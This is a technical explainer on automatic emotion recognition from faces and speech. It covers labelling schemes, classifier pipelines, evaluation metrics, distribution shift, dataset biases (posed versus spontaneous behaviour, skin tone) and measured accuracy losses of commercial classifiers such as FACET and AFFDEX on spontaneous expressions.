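# Emotion recognition from spontaneous faces and voices: why classifiers lose accuracy and how to make them robust to noisy images and recordings

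## What emotion classifiers do and how their accuracy is measured

An emotion classifier is a model that takes a face image, video or voice recording and returns an emotion, either as a category such as anger or as scores on scales such as negative to positive. Emotion recognition is part of affective computing, a field that takes its name from a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Rosalind Picard. Developers want to use these classifiers in customer service, cars, teaching robots and mental health assessment, where the people being recorded are unlikely to be acting.

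Emotion classifiers mostly learn from examples labelled by human annotators, and an answer counts as correct when it matches the annotators' label. If a miserable person smiles and five annotators write down "happiness", the classifier is right when it answers "happiness". A score computed from these labels therefore cannot show whether the person felt the emotion.

### Labels and action units

The more common labelling scheme uses a short list of categories. Most lists start from the six basic emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman proposed (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and add neutral. Often they also add contempt, for a total of eight. In a speech classifier competition described by Goncalves, Salman and colleagues (2024) in *Odyssey 2024*, at least five annotators judged each podcast clip. Each annotator picked one main emotion, and the most frequent choice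 became the label.

Annotators also rated those clips from 1 to 7 on three dimensions, valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to active) and dominance (weak to strong), and the average rating became the target. These ratings preserve differences that categories hide. Mild irritation and rage, for example, both count as anger but differ greatly in arousal. The two podcast collections in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026), one in English and one in Taiwanese Mandarin, follow the same protocol, with both categories and dimensional ratings. Face researchers usually drop dominance and score valence and arousal from −1 to 1.

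Action units describe facial movements without naming an emotion. The Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, numbers each visible movement. For example, AU4 lowers the brows, AU12 raises the lip corners, and AU26 drops the jaw. Textbooks pair emotions with combinations of action units. Happiness is AU6 (raised cheeks) with AU12, and surprise is raised brows, raised upper eyelids and a dropped jaw. Prototypicality is how closely a face matches the textbook combination, so a polite smile without raised cheeks is less prototypical than a broad grin.

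### From a face to an emotion

*OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence of steps in a free toolkit for analysing faces. A small detection network scans the image and returns a box around each face, with a confidence score. The network can miss a badly lit or half-covered face, and the later steps then cannot analyse it.

The next step is alignment. Software locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, then rotates, scales and crops the image so that every face has the same size, orientation and position. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, November 2026), a toolkit, includes this step because differences in head pose and face size significantly degrade all later analysis. In OpenFace 3.0, a dedicated network then refines the landmarks. For each landmark, it produces a heatmap, in effect a probability for every position in the image, and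 uses the probability-weighted average as the landmark's position.

A second network turns the aligned face into a long list of numbers, called features. Hu and colleagues took the output of the last hidden layer of a network that other researchers had trained to recognise identities, and added the landmark coordinates. A final layer converts the combined list into a score for each of eight emotions, and the classifier picks the emotion with the highest score. Before deep learning, researchers designed the features by hand. One popular method counted the edges in each direction within each small patch of the image, and a simple classifier such as a support vector machine used the counts to predict the emotion. Learned features do better on almost every task, as Wu and colleagues note, but are hard to interpret.

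A classifier that scores each frame separately produces 30 sets of scores a second for video at 30 frames a second, and these must be combined into one answer. The simplest methods average the scores or take the most common emotion. Taking the most common emotion can miss brief expressions. For example, a half-second smile fills 15 of the 60 frames in a two-second clip, so if the other frames are neutral, the result is neutral. Video models instead combine information across frames inside the network. They either pass each frame's features to another network that models their order or process the whole clip at once, across both space and time. The video models in OpenAHBU take two-second clips.

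### From a voice to an emotion

Speech has no natural frame-by-frame label, so researchers first cut a recording into segments with one speaker each. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) uses podcast segments of 3 to 11 seconds.

The older method computes acoustic features by formula. Software splits the segment into short overlapping frames, measures pitch, energy and the shape of the spectrum in every frame, and summarises each measurement across the segment with statistics such as the mean. One standard set, eGeMAPS, uses 20-millisecond frames that start every 10 milliseconds and produces 88 numbers per recording, according to *Benchmarking Adult Addressee Classification Across Child- and Adult-Directed Speech Datasets* (2026). Early systems fed such numbers to a support vector machine. Nobody has found a feature set that works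 best everywhere, which *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) attributes to how much speech varies with speaker, content and speaking rate.

Most current systems start with a large pretrained network, often a self-supervised speech model, which has learned from unlabelled audio. WavLM, the most common one in this field, was trained on 94,000 hours of speech. It learned to predict masked stretches of audio, and its training also included denoising. The large version outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers every 20 milliseconds, so a five-second utterance becomes about 250 vectors.

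Pooling combines the frame vectors into a single vector. Plain averaging over time, one of the options in *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction* (2026), weights every frame equally, whether it contains a pause or a shout. The baseline system of Goncalves and colleagues uses attentive statistics pooling, in which the network learns a weight for each frame and computes the weighted mean and standard deviation. A few ordinary layers then map the pooled vector to emotion scores.

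Complex layers added after the speech model seem to improve accuracy only a little. In *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) used three small convolutional layers, an average over time and a two-layer classifier, and added a branch for the transcript. They finished among the top three teams in a 2025 competition on podcast speech. In *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*, Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025) found that combining audio and text models worked well across that competition.

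### Scoring categories

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. It is easy to misread because it depends on the test set as much as on the classifier. OpenAHBU's expression model gets 64% on AffectNet, a collection of face photographs taken in the wild (without control of light, pose or background), and 93% on RAF-DB, another such collection. Accuracy can also vary with who measures it. Hu and colleagues reported 60% for OpenFace 3.0 on AffectNet, but Wu and colleagues got 54% when they ran the toolkit themselves.

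Two further measures look at one emotion at a time. Recall for anger is the share of the truly angry clips that the classifier labels angry. Precision for anger is the share of its "angry" answers that are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

F1 = 2 × correct answers for the class / (times predicted + times it truly occurs).

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so fear counts as much as neutral however rare fear is.

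Suppose a test set holds 100 clips: 80 neutral, 10 happy, 6 angry and 4 sad. A classifier that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 is 2 × 80 / (100 + 80), or 0.89, for neutral and zero for each of the other three emotions. Macro-F1, the mean of these four scores, is therefore 0.89 / 4, or about 0.22. Only the low macro-F1 shows that the classifier has learned nothing about emotion.

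Real data have the same problem in milder form. In the development set that Feng and colleagues used, 29% of the clips labelled with one of the eight emotions are neutral, so a system that always answered "neutral" would have 29% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.06. Their best single system did much better, with 54.5% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.41, but it still misclassified almost half the clips.

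Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* that researchers use the name "macro-F1" for two different metrics. Some average the F1 scores of the classes, as above. Others average precision and recall across the classes first and then combine the two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5. For example, a test set might have a thousand neutral clips and one angry clip, and a classifier might label every clip "angry" except one neutral clip. Neutral then has perfect precision and near-zero recall, and anger has near-zero precision and perfect recall. Both F1 scores are close to zero, so the first kind of macro-F1 is too. But average precision and average recall are each about 0.5, so the second kind is also about 0.5. Goncalves and colleagues use the first kind. Readers often cannot tell which kind a paper uses. Of 42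 overview papers for language-processing competitions that Opitz examined, fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric.

Macro recall, which speech researchers usually call unweighted average recall, is the mean of the recall for each class. Of the common metrics Opitz analyses, only macro recall stays the same when the class frequencies change but the classifier's behaviour within each class does not. For example, with four emotions, a classifier that always predicts neutral scores 0.25 whether 80% or 8% of the clips are neutral. Macro-F1 can change with the class frequencies, so macro-F1 scores from test sets with different mixes of emotions are not strictly comparable.

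### Scoring agreement

Kappa corrects agreement for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is mainly used to compare annotators. If two people each labelled 80% of clips neutral and 20% angry at random, they would agree on 68% of clips (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance. Researchers can also score a classifier this way by treating it as one annotator and the reference labels as the other, as *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) explains. A classifier that always answers neutral then scores zero.

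Scores on dimensions need a different measure, because a prediction of 4.8 for a true 5 is nearly right. The usual choice is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). With ρ for the ordinary correlation between true and predicted scores, σ for their standard deviations and μ for their means,

CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²).

The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) penalizes errors of offset and scale, which ordinary correlation ignores. If predictions follow the true arousal scores perfectly but are always one point too high, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 1 but the CCC is 0.67. If the predictions follow the true scores perfectly with no offset but have half the spread, the CCC is 0.8. A model that gave almost the same middling score to every clip would have a CCC near zero. In the 2024 competition, the baseline's CCC was 0.61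 for valence, 0.57 for arousal and 0.42 for dominance, and no team beat its average across the three.

### When the data change

A test score predicts performance in use only if the test data resemble what the classifier will meet. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) divides it by cause, and the division carries over to emotion with little change. Write Y for the emotion, Z for what the face or voice physically does and X for the image or recording. If the emotion shapes the movement and the movement shapes the recording, then

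P(X, Z, Y) = P(Y) × P(Z | Y) × P(X | Z),

and each factor can change while the others hold still.

When P(Z | Y) changes, people express the same emotion differently, so angry people recorded in use don't look or sound like the angry people in the training data. The equivalent in medicine is a disease that presents differently in a new group of patients. Correcting for such a change requires strong assumptions about what the difference is. When P(X | Z) changes, the expression is the same but the signal is damaged, for example because a smile was filmed in dim light or a shout was recorded from across the room. Engineers have more options here, since they can standardise the input or train on artificially damaged copies.

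Posed behaviour is acted or produced on instruction, while spontaneous behaviour occurs when nobody is performing for the recording. Capture conditions cover the camera, light, head angle, microphone, distance, room, noise and compression. Behaviour and capture conditions vary independently, so a classifier that loses accuracy on recordings of spontaneous behaviour may be failing because of the behaviour, the capture conditions or both. Each cause needs its own remedy.

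The remaining kind of shift concerns the labels or their frequencies. A change in P(Y) alone is called a prior shift. The 2025 speech competition included one by design. Neutral clips made up 45% of the training clips that had one of the eight emotions, but only 12.5% of the test set, which had 400 clips per emotion. If the new frequencies are known, Bayes' rule corrects the scores by multiplying each one by the emotion's new frequency divided by its old frequency, then rescaling them to sum to 1. For example, a classifier trained on 80% neutral and 20% angry calls might give a clip 0.6 for neutral and 0.4 for anger. On a complaints line where half the calls are angry, the corrected scores are 0.27 and 0.73, so the prediction changes from neutral to anger.

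Labels can also change while the recordings stay the same. For example, new annotators, or annotators following new instructions, may label a recording "sad" that was previously labeled "neutral". Reweighting does not fix this, so someone may have to relabel part of the data.

Frequency correction also assumes that nothing else has shifted, a condition that *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) stresses. A change in image quality can affect a model's outputs much as a change in class frequencies does. If a classifier in a shop starts labeling faces "sad" twice as often, more customers may be sad or a lamp may have failed, and the label counts alone do not show which.

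## Choosing data: posed or spontaneous behaviour, controlled or uncontrolled capture

Someone building an emotion classifier usually starts from a public dataset. Its most important properties are whether the people in it were performing and whether anyone controlled the light, camera and microphone. A dataset's name and description are poor guides to either. Several face datasets that researchers call "in the wild" consist largely of film acting, and the best-known dataset of natural emotional speech excludes noisy recordings.

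### Asking people to perform

The simplest way to collect facial expressions is to ask people to pose them. *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)* (Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, 2010) describes a dataset made this way. An experimenter told participants to perform 23 facial displays, some of them single action units and others combinations. The dataset has 593 short sequences from 123 people, each running from a neutral face to the peak of the expression, so none shows how an expression fades.

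People do not always produce the face they were asked for. Lucey and colleagues therefore compared each CK+ sequence with the textbook combinations of action units, first strictly and then more loosely, and then watched it to judge whether it looked like the emotion. A lowered brow, for example, counted against surprise. Only 327 of the 593 sequences kept an emotion label. This selection made the labels more trustworthy, but it also made the labelled sequences more prototypical than the full set of performances.

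Emo-DB, a German speech dataset, went through similar pruning. Ten professional actors spoke the same ten sentences in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echo. They used six emotions and a neutral voice, imagining a fitting situation each time. Twenty students then judged the recordings, and the first public version included only those where at least 80% of the judges recognised the intended emotion. That left out 281 of 817 recordings, including almost half the sad ones. *EmoDB 2.0* (Burkhardt, Schrüfer and colleagues, 2025) released the omitted recordings after more than 3,000 studies had used the dataset.

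Burkhardt and colleagues argue that acted speech is still useful, partly because it is easy to record without disturbance, so researchers can add noise in known amounts. This makes it suitable for noise experiments, but it is a poor reason to train classifiers on acted speech if they are meant for spontaneous behaviour. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* (Krumhuber et al., 2020) found that posed faces were more prototypical than spontaneous ones and that observers rated them as less natural.

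Some researchers give actors a scene and a partner instead of a fixed sentence. IEMOCAP, for example, has about 12 hours of dialogue from ten actors. Responding to a partner should bring an actor's timing closer to that of ordinary conversation. But Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025), in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, still regard using professional actors as a barrier to natural emotion.

### Evoking an emotion

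Induction means deliberately evoking an emotion without asking anyone to display it. *A High-Resolution Spontaneous 3D Dynamic Facial Expression Database*, by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, describes the BP4D dataset, for which 41 young adults did eight tasks run by a professional actor and director. Participants heard a joke, watched a documentary about an emergency involving a child, were startled by a siren and improvised a silly song. They also played a game with some physical danger, held a hand in ice water, listened to the experimenter insult them and smelled something unpleasant.

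Participants rated their own feelings after the tasks, which gives a rare check on whether induction works. In seven of the eight tasks, most people rated the intended emotion highest. The exception was the insult task, where most participants reported at least a little anger but no single emotion clearly came first. Labelling those clips "anger" because of the task therefore records only the emotion the experimenter intended.

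For BP4D, Zhang and colleagues kept only the most expressive part of each task, about a minute on average. The dataset therefore has few inexpressive faces, which would make up most of a classifier's input in a car or a classroom.

DISFA is a simpler dataset, for which 27 people watched a four-minute video in front of a stereo camera (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017, *AffectNet*). Its labels are action units, so a developer cannot train a classifier of emotion categories on it directly. *Extended DISFA Dataset* (Mavadati, Sanger and Mahoor, 2016) presents an extension with both posed and spontaneous expressions from the same people, so researchers can compare the two without also changing the faces.

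A person watching a film alone also has no one to express emotion to. Heesen, Szenteczki and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of social context on human facial and gestural emotion expressions*, found that an audience affects both facial expressions and hand gestures, although the effects were nuanced. Recordings of groups provide some of this missing social context. *Sayette Group Formation Task (GFT) Spontaneous Facial Expression Database* (2017) covers 96 people interacting without a script in groups of three.

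Researchers can also induce emotions outside a laboratory. AM-FED, for example, has 242 webcam videos of people watching Super Bowl commercials in whatever lighting they had.

### Taking clips from films and the web

Films offer thousands of faces in varied light and from varied angles. To build *DFEW*, Jiang, Zong and colleagues (2020) downloaded more than 1,500 films and hired dozens of students to cut out clips showing one of seven expressions. Each student could take at most 20 clips from a film and earned extra for rare expressions such as disgust and fear. The students collected 16,372 clips, but even with the bonus, only 146 of the 12,059 clips with a clear single label show disgust.

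Jiang and colleagues justify the method by saying that films mimic real life, so actors' faces should show the expressions of real situations. This argument is weak because actors have to make emotions legible to an audience, which pushes their performances towards textbook expressions. AFEW, an older set of 1,809 clips from 54 films, is openly labelled as acted, since its name stands for "Acted Facial Expressions in the Wild". CAER takes its clips from 79 television shows.

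In these datasets, "in the wild" describes only the capture conditions, which the researchers did not control but the film crew did. The crew carefully controls light and focus. When a scene is dark, somebody usually made it dark on purpose and checked that the audience could still follow it. Nobody makes that check for footage from a cheap camera above a shop door, so it may be too dark to follow.

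The practice continues. The video expression model that Wu and colleagues released in November 2026 relies on the DFEW, FERV39k and MAFW collections. MAFW's clips come from films, television dramas and short online videos.

Web photographs have a different bias, because somebody chose to publish each one. Mollahosseini and colleagues built AffectNet by sending 1,250 queries, such as "furious young lady", to three search engines in six languages. Annotators labelled 12% of the faces returned by anger queries as angry and 30% as happy. They labelled only 4% of the faces returned by fear queries as fearful. Mollahosseini and colleagues suspect that people prefer to publish cheerful pictures. AffectNet contains 146,198 happy faces and 5,264 disgusted ones.

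AffectNet also has few examples of covered faces for developers who expect masks or sunglasses. When its makers ran a commercial face-analysis service on 50,000 of the images, the service detected a covered mouth in about 1% and covered eyes in 0.5%.

Online video can come closer to ordinary behaviour. The Aff-Wild dataset, described in *Deep Affect Prediction in-the-wild* (2018), consists of YouTube videos of people reacting to things, with varied lighting, head angles and obstructions. Some of the people in them may still be performing for their viewers.

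The table places these datasets by behaviour and capture. It also includes MSP-Podcast, a collection of podcast speech.

| | Controlled capture | Uncontrolled capture |
|---|---|---|
| Posed | CK+ (except for some unrequested smiles), Emo-DB, IEMOCAP | AFEW, DFEW and CAER (film and television acting); part of AffectNet and RAF-DB |
| Spontaneous | DISFA and BP4D (induced), GFT (conversation) | AM-FED (induced, at home), Aff-Wild, MSP-Podcast (filtered for clean sound); part of AffectNet and RAF-DB |

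The table also helps with choosing comparisons. Suppose a classifier trained on CK+ does badly on Aff-Wild, which differs from CK+ in both behaviour and capture conditions. Testing it on DFEW, which mostly changes the capture conditions, and on BP4D, which mostly changes the behaviour, would help separate the two effects. The separation would be imperfect because the datasets also differ in the people recorded and the labelling methods.

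### Auditing photographs for posing and skin colour

AffectNet and RAF-DB appear in both rows of the table because of an audit by Khan and Stinson (2025), *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*. They sampled 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, with equal numbers for each emotion label, and judged whether each one was posed.

Khan and Stinson used action units to identify posed smiles, which had raised lip corners and parted lips but no raised cheeks. No accepted test exists for the other expressions, so they looked for signs of a staged picture. They counted an image as posed if it showed a recognisable actor in a film or television scene, had a plain, single-colour background, or showed someone looking straight at the camera under bright artificial light.

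By these rules, 46.5% of the AffectNet sample (95% confidence interval 41.3% to 51.6%) and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample (30.4% to 40.2%) were posed. The AffectNet figure was this high even though its makers had already filtered out popular stock-photo sites to avoid unnatural poses.

These percentages are rough and could be too high or too low. A quick, polite smile at a colleague often lacks raised cheeks, so it could be counted as posed even though nobody is performing it for a camera. A model posing in a park with a convincing grin would be counted as spontaneous. Khan and Stinson also sampled each emotion equally, so their percentages do not describe the full datasets, where happy faces dominate. Still, even if the true shares were only half as large, about a fifth of the images that developers treat as natural would be posed.

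Khan and Stinson also graded skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale from dermatology. Only 4% of the sampled images showed people with the two darkest tones.

They then ran two classifiers, one trained on each dataset, on FairFace, a face collection with more balanced race labels. They looked at faces that the classifiers had labelled as showing anger, sadness, contempt or disgust. Of those that FairFace's annotators judged to be White, 23.4% were in fact smiling, compared with 33% of Black faces and 37.7% of Southeast Asian faces. The gap was larger for neutral faces, which made up 32.7% of the negative predictions for White faces and 51.2% for Black faces.

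The audit is good evidence of a problem, but it does not measure how often a smiling Black person gets a negative label. The percentages describe the classifiers' negative answers, so they would also change if one group smiled more often in the test images. The audit does not establish the cause either, and the samples included too few dark-skinned people for Khan and Stinson to check whether the annotators' labels were also biased.

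### Filtering podcasts for clean, emotional speech

MSP-Podcast supplied the clips for the 2024 and 2025 speech competitions. Busso and colleagues worked on it for ten years. The final release, version 2.0, has 409 hours of speech, made up of 267,905 single-speaker turns from 6,007 podcasts.

The team began filtering during the search, looking for podcasts on subjects likely to bring out emotion, with licences that allow sharing, and avoiding background music and heavy noise. Software then split most of the podcasts into turns. The team kept turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds, because listeners need some context to judge an emotion and the emotion may change during a longer turn. Software cut longer turns at pauses of at least 0.3 seconds and dropped any turn with fewer than five words.

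The team then checked the sound, rejecting a turn if music filled more than half of it, if another tool detected a second speaker, or if the estimated signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was below 15 dB. At 15 dB, speech has about 32 times the power of the noise.

Millions of turns passed, and most were probably neutral. To avoid paying people to label them all, Busso and colleagues ran many existing emotion models over the turns, ranked the results and picked the turns most likely to be emotional. Some of these models were trained on acted datasets, including IEMOCAP. Finally, a trained evaluator listened to every selected turn and removed any with remaining music, excessive noise, unintelligible speech, several speakers or profanity.

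The speech that passes these checks is natural and recorded in good conditions. A classifier can do very well on it without ever processing a noisy recording, so a high score on MSP-Podcast doesn't measure robustness to noise. The checks also exclude some behaviour. For example, a recording of an angry customer who swears and talks over the agent would fail at least two of them.

Emotions are also more frequent in the corpus than in ordinary podcast speech. Busso and colleagues built the Test 2 set by labelling every usable turn from 117 podcasts, without the emotion models' help. In Test 2, 45.8% of turns are neutral and 3.6% are angry, compared with about 30% and 13.5% in the whole corpus. A classifier trained on the corpus will therefore tend to predict anger too often in everyday speech.

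Correcting the frequencies would not fully solve this, because the models could only retrieve emotion they could detect. Quiet anger that all of them classified as neutral was less likely to enter the corpus. Busso and colleagues used more than 48 selection criteria to reduce this bias. Their best baseline still has a macro-F1 of only 0.21 on Test 2, against 0.30 on the main test set, although annotators also agreed less about the Test 2 clips.

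Test 2 went through the same noise filters, so it cannot test robustness to noise either. Developers can instead use re-recorded versions of the corpus. One team played the clips in a sound booth together with radio noise at chosen SNRs, and another recorded them with a microphone on a moving robot. The speech is the same as in the original clips, so a lower score on these versions suggests that the capture conditions are the cause.

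### A checklist for auditing a dataset

Khan and Stinson's samples of about 380 images had a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. A random sample of a few hundred items is therefore enough for most checks that need human judgement.

1. Find out where the recordings came from and what the people in them had been told to do. If the sources are mixed, place each one in the table separately.
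2. Have two people independently mark a random sample as posed, spontaneous or impossible to tell. Report how many fall in the last group, since it may be large.
3. Measure SNR, face size, head angle and the share of covered faces. Compare them with recordings from the place where the classifier will run.
4. Ask what the makers discarded. Jiang and colleagues dropped 362 labelled DFEW clips because software found a face in fewer than half the frames. The standard benchmark of 11,697 clips therefore excludes some of the hardest video. If the discarded material still exists, test on it.
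5. Check whether a model helped to select the samples, and compare the emotion frequencies with those in an unselected sample.
6. Count people as well as clips, by skin tone, sex, age and language. Do this separately for posed and spontaneous material. CK+ includes 122 smiles that nobody requested, and 91% of the people who gave them were women. A model trained to tell those smiles from the posed ones could partly be learning to tell women from men.
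7. Keep each person, and each source video, on one side of the split between training and test data. The official FERV39k split assigns clips at random, which can put the same actor on both sides.
8. Before a cross-corpus test, look for shared clips. MAFW includes material from DFEW and AFEW, so a classifier trained on DFEW may already have seen some of the MAFW test clips.

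## Measuring the loss of accuracy on spontaneous faces

In 2020 Krumhuber et al. ran FACET, a commercial emotion classifier, on 3,812 videos of 855 people from 14 databases. FACET picked the right emotion out of six for 70.3% of the posed videos and 44.5% of the spontaneous ones. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The spontaneous videos were also recorded in laboratories, where researchers induced the emotions with film clips or tasks, so the 26-point gap does not measure how much accuracy changes outside the laboratory.

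FACET gives every frame a logarithmic evidence score for each emotion. A score of 0 means even odds that the emotion is present, 1 means ten to one, and 2 means a hundred to one. Krumhuber et al. converted the scores to odds, added them up over the whole video and chose the emotion with the largest total. One frame with a score of 2 therefore counts as much as a hundred frames with a score of 0, so a brief but clear expression can determine which emotion is chosen.

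| Database | Behaviour | Videos | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADFES | Posed | 131 | 97% |
| CK | Posed | 309 | 97% |
| STOIC | Posed | 60 | 80% |
| BU-4DFE | Posed | 467 | 68% |
| MMI | Posed (17 videos spontaneous) | 191 | 64% |
| UT Dallas | Spontaneous | 961 | 58% |
| MPI | Posed | 80 | 55% |
| D3D-FACS | Posed | 67 | 54% |
| DaFEx | Posed | 286 | 52% |
| FG-NET | Spontaneous | 324 | 43% |
| DISFA | Spontaneous | 243 | 35% |
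| GEMEP | Posed | 50 | 34% |
| BINED | Spontaneous | 492 | 28% |
| DynEmo | Spontaneous | 151 | 26% |

Weighting every database equally gives averages of about 67% for posed and 38% for spontaneous behaviour, so one or two large databases do not explain the gap. However, some spontaneous databases have higher scores than some posed ones.

FACET did worse on GEMEP than on most of the spontaneous databases, even though GEMEP is posed. The GEMEP actors played out emotional scenarios and were free to choose their movements, whereas the people in ADFES, CK and STOIC followed instructions to make a particular face. The GEMEP actors also moved their heads a lot. With only 50 videos, FACET's 34% accuracy on GEMEP could be off by 13 points in either direction.

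UT Dallas, by contrast, was labelled by its makers, who watched the recordings and judged which emotion each clip showed (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020, *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*). This method favours clips with an easily recognised expression. Of the 470 clips that Dupré and colleagues used, 196 show happiness, the easiest emotion for these classifiers, and only 3 show anger. UT Dallas also supplies 44% of the spontaneous videos in the FACET test. FACET was right only about a third of the time on the other four spontaneous databases combined.

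### Did FACET train on its own test?

The 97% for CK may overstate FACET's accuracy, because FACET grew out of CERT, a research program trained on the same recordings. According to *The Computer Expression Recognition Toolbox (CERT)* (Littlewort, Whitehill and colleagues, 2011), the part of CERT that infers emotions from action units was trained entirely on CK. The action-unit detectors were trained on CK, posed videos from MMI and several other collections, some of which contain spontaneous expressions.

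Littlewort and colleagues also tested CERT on 26 people from the later extension of CK who were not in its training data. It classified 87% of 86 frames correctly, including all 43 neutral faces, which works out to 32 of the 43 emotional frames, or 74%. This score is not directly comparable with FACET's 97% on CK, because 8 of CERT's 11 mistakes were "neutral" answers, which Krumhuber et al. did not allow. Without that option, CERT would have scored between 74% and 93%, so familiarity with the faces may have added anywhere from a few points to many to FACET's result.

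It can't explain the whole gap. FACET did just as well on ADFES, which is not on CERT's training list, and much worse on MMI, which is. Leaving out both CK and MMI lowers the posed average to about 64%, still some 20 points above the spontaneous one. (FACET's developers may have added training data after 2011, so the list does not settle the matter for ADFES.)

### Eight commercial classifiers

Dupré and colleagues tested whether other products had the same weakness by running eight commercial classifiers on 467 posed videos from BU-4DFE and the 470 spontaneous ones from UT Dallas. Overall accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%, with FACET the most accurate, compared with 72% for 14 human observers. The two best classifiers came close to the human observers on posed faces, but most of the eight did worse on spontaneous ones. The classifiers also confused much the same emotions as people did on posed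 faces, but the resemblance was much weaker on spontaneous ones.

This comparison probably understates the loss. BU-4DFE has equal numbers of each emotion, while 42% of the UT Dallas clips show happiness, so the spontaneous half of the test was easier than it would have been with balanced emotions. The results also describe the products as of 2020. Apple had bought FACET's maker some years earlier, and FACET was already off the market.

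### AFFDEX on five sets of spontaneous video

*A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* (February 2026) avoids the problem of unequal emotions by using the same number of clips for each. Researchers at University College London drew 50 clips from each of five databases of spontaneous expressions: BINED, BP4D, DISFA, EB+ and Emognition. Each set of 50 had ten clips per emotion, five of men and five of women. The databases held too few angry clips, so the test covered only happiness, sadness, fear, disgust and surprise. The researchers tested AFFDEX, one of the eight products in the 2020 comparison.

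AFFDEX classified 34.4% of the 250 clips correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five emotions. Almost all of this advantage came from happiness.

| Emotion | Share of these clips recognised (recall) | Share of these answers that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 94% | 36% |
| Surprise | 24% | 36% |
| Disgust | 24% | 29% |
| Fear | 16% | 36% |
| Sadness | 14% | 70% |

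AFFDEX correctly labelled 39 of the 200 clips showing the other four emotions, which is no better than chance. The 94% for happiness overstates how well AFFDEX recognises it, because AFFDEX labelled 132 of the 250 clips as happiness and was wrong about 85 of them. It gave that label to roughly 62% of the fear clips, 59% of the disgust clips and 45% of the surprise clips. Macro-F1 works out at 0.30.

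Accuracy also depends on the mix of emotions in the test set. If AFFDEX kept its recall for each emotion on a set with the same mix as the UT Dallas sample, its accuracy would rise from 34% to about 52%.

Accuracy ranged from 30% on DISFA to 42% on Emognition, but the differences between databases were not statistically significant. The difference between the sexes was significant, with AFFDEX right on 40% of the clips of men and 28.8% of the clips of women. More than half of that gap comes from disgust, which AFFDEX recognised in 10 of 25 men and 2 of 25 women. Perhaps the women smiled more while disgusted, which would fit the way AFFDEX treats smiles, but the researchers did not test this.

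### How a frightened smile scores as happiness

AFFDEX estimates how strongly each of 19 action units is present and derives emotion scores from 0 to 100 from those estimates. To see how much each action unit matters, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts AFFDEX's emotion scores from its action-unit scores. In that model, AU12 (raised lip corners) has 74% of the total weight for happiness. A single action unit also has most of the weight for disgust (AU9, wrinkled nose, 62%) and fear (AU5, raised upper eyelids, 61%).

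Suppose a woman playing BP4D's game with physical danger gives a tense smile with wide eyes. Her lip corners (AU12) rise two standard deviations above the average for the clips, her upper eyelids (AU5) rise one, and the rest of her face is average. Each standard deviation of AU12 adds 24.4 points to the happiness score and takes 1.1 points off the fear score. Each standard deviation of AU5 adds 6.9 points to fear and leaves happiness almost unchanged. Happiness therefore gains about 49 points and fear gains less than 5. Her eyelids would have to rise more than seven standard deviations for fear to gain as much as happiness, which no face is likely to do.

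The fitted model also scores a polite smile as happy. An increase of one standard deviation in cheek raising adds only 3.3 points, so a smile without raised cheeks scores only slightly lower. For example, someone who smells something foul, wrinkles her nose slightly and smiles at the experimenter out of courtesy will probably score as happy.

The fitted model only approximates AFFDEX. It explains 92% of the variation in the happiness scores but only 56% for fear, so the figures for fear are rougher. But FACET behaved similarly. AU12 was also its strongest cue for happiness, and it often labelled fear and surprise as happiness on DynEmo, BINED and DISFA. Krumhuber et al. attribute this to people smiling in those clips.

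Training on spontaneous faces does not solve this problem by itself. AFFDEX's developers trained it on AM-FED, a set of webcam recordings of people watching commercials. That may have helped it detect real smiles, but a correctly detected smile still leads to the wrong answer if the next step treats every smile as happiness.

### Untypical, subtle and ambiguous faces

Smiles account for many of the errors, but not for those on the sad clips, most of which AFFDEX labelled as surprise, disgust or something else. To describe what makes a face hard to classify in general, *Human and machine recognition of dynamic and static facial expressions* (Kim, Küster and colleagues, 2023) defines three measures that software can compute.

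Prototypicality adds up the classifier's scores for the textbook combinations of action units, with a weight of 1 for a full combination and 0.75 for a major variant. Complexity is the average probability across all 20 action units that FACET detects, whether or not they belong to the emotion, so a face that barely moves scores low. Ambiguity is the normalised entropy of the emotion probabilities,

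ambiguity = −Σ p log p / log 6,

where p is the probability of each of the six emotions and the probabilities sum to 1. It is 0 when one emotion has all the probability and 1 when all six have equal shares. An even split between fear and surprise gives 0.39.

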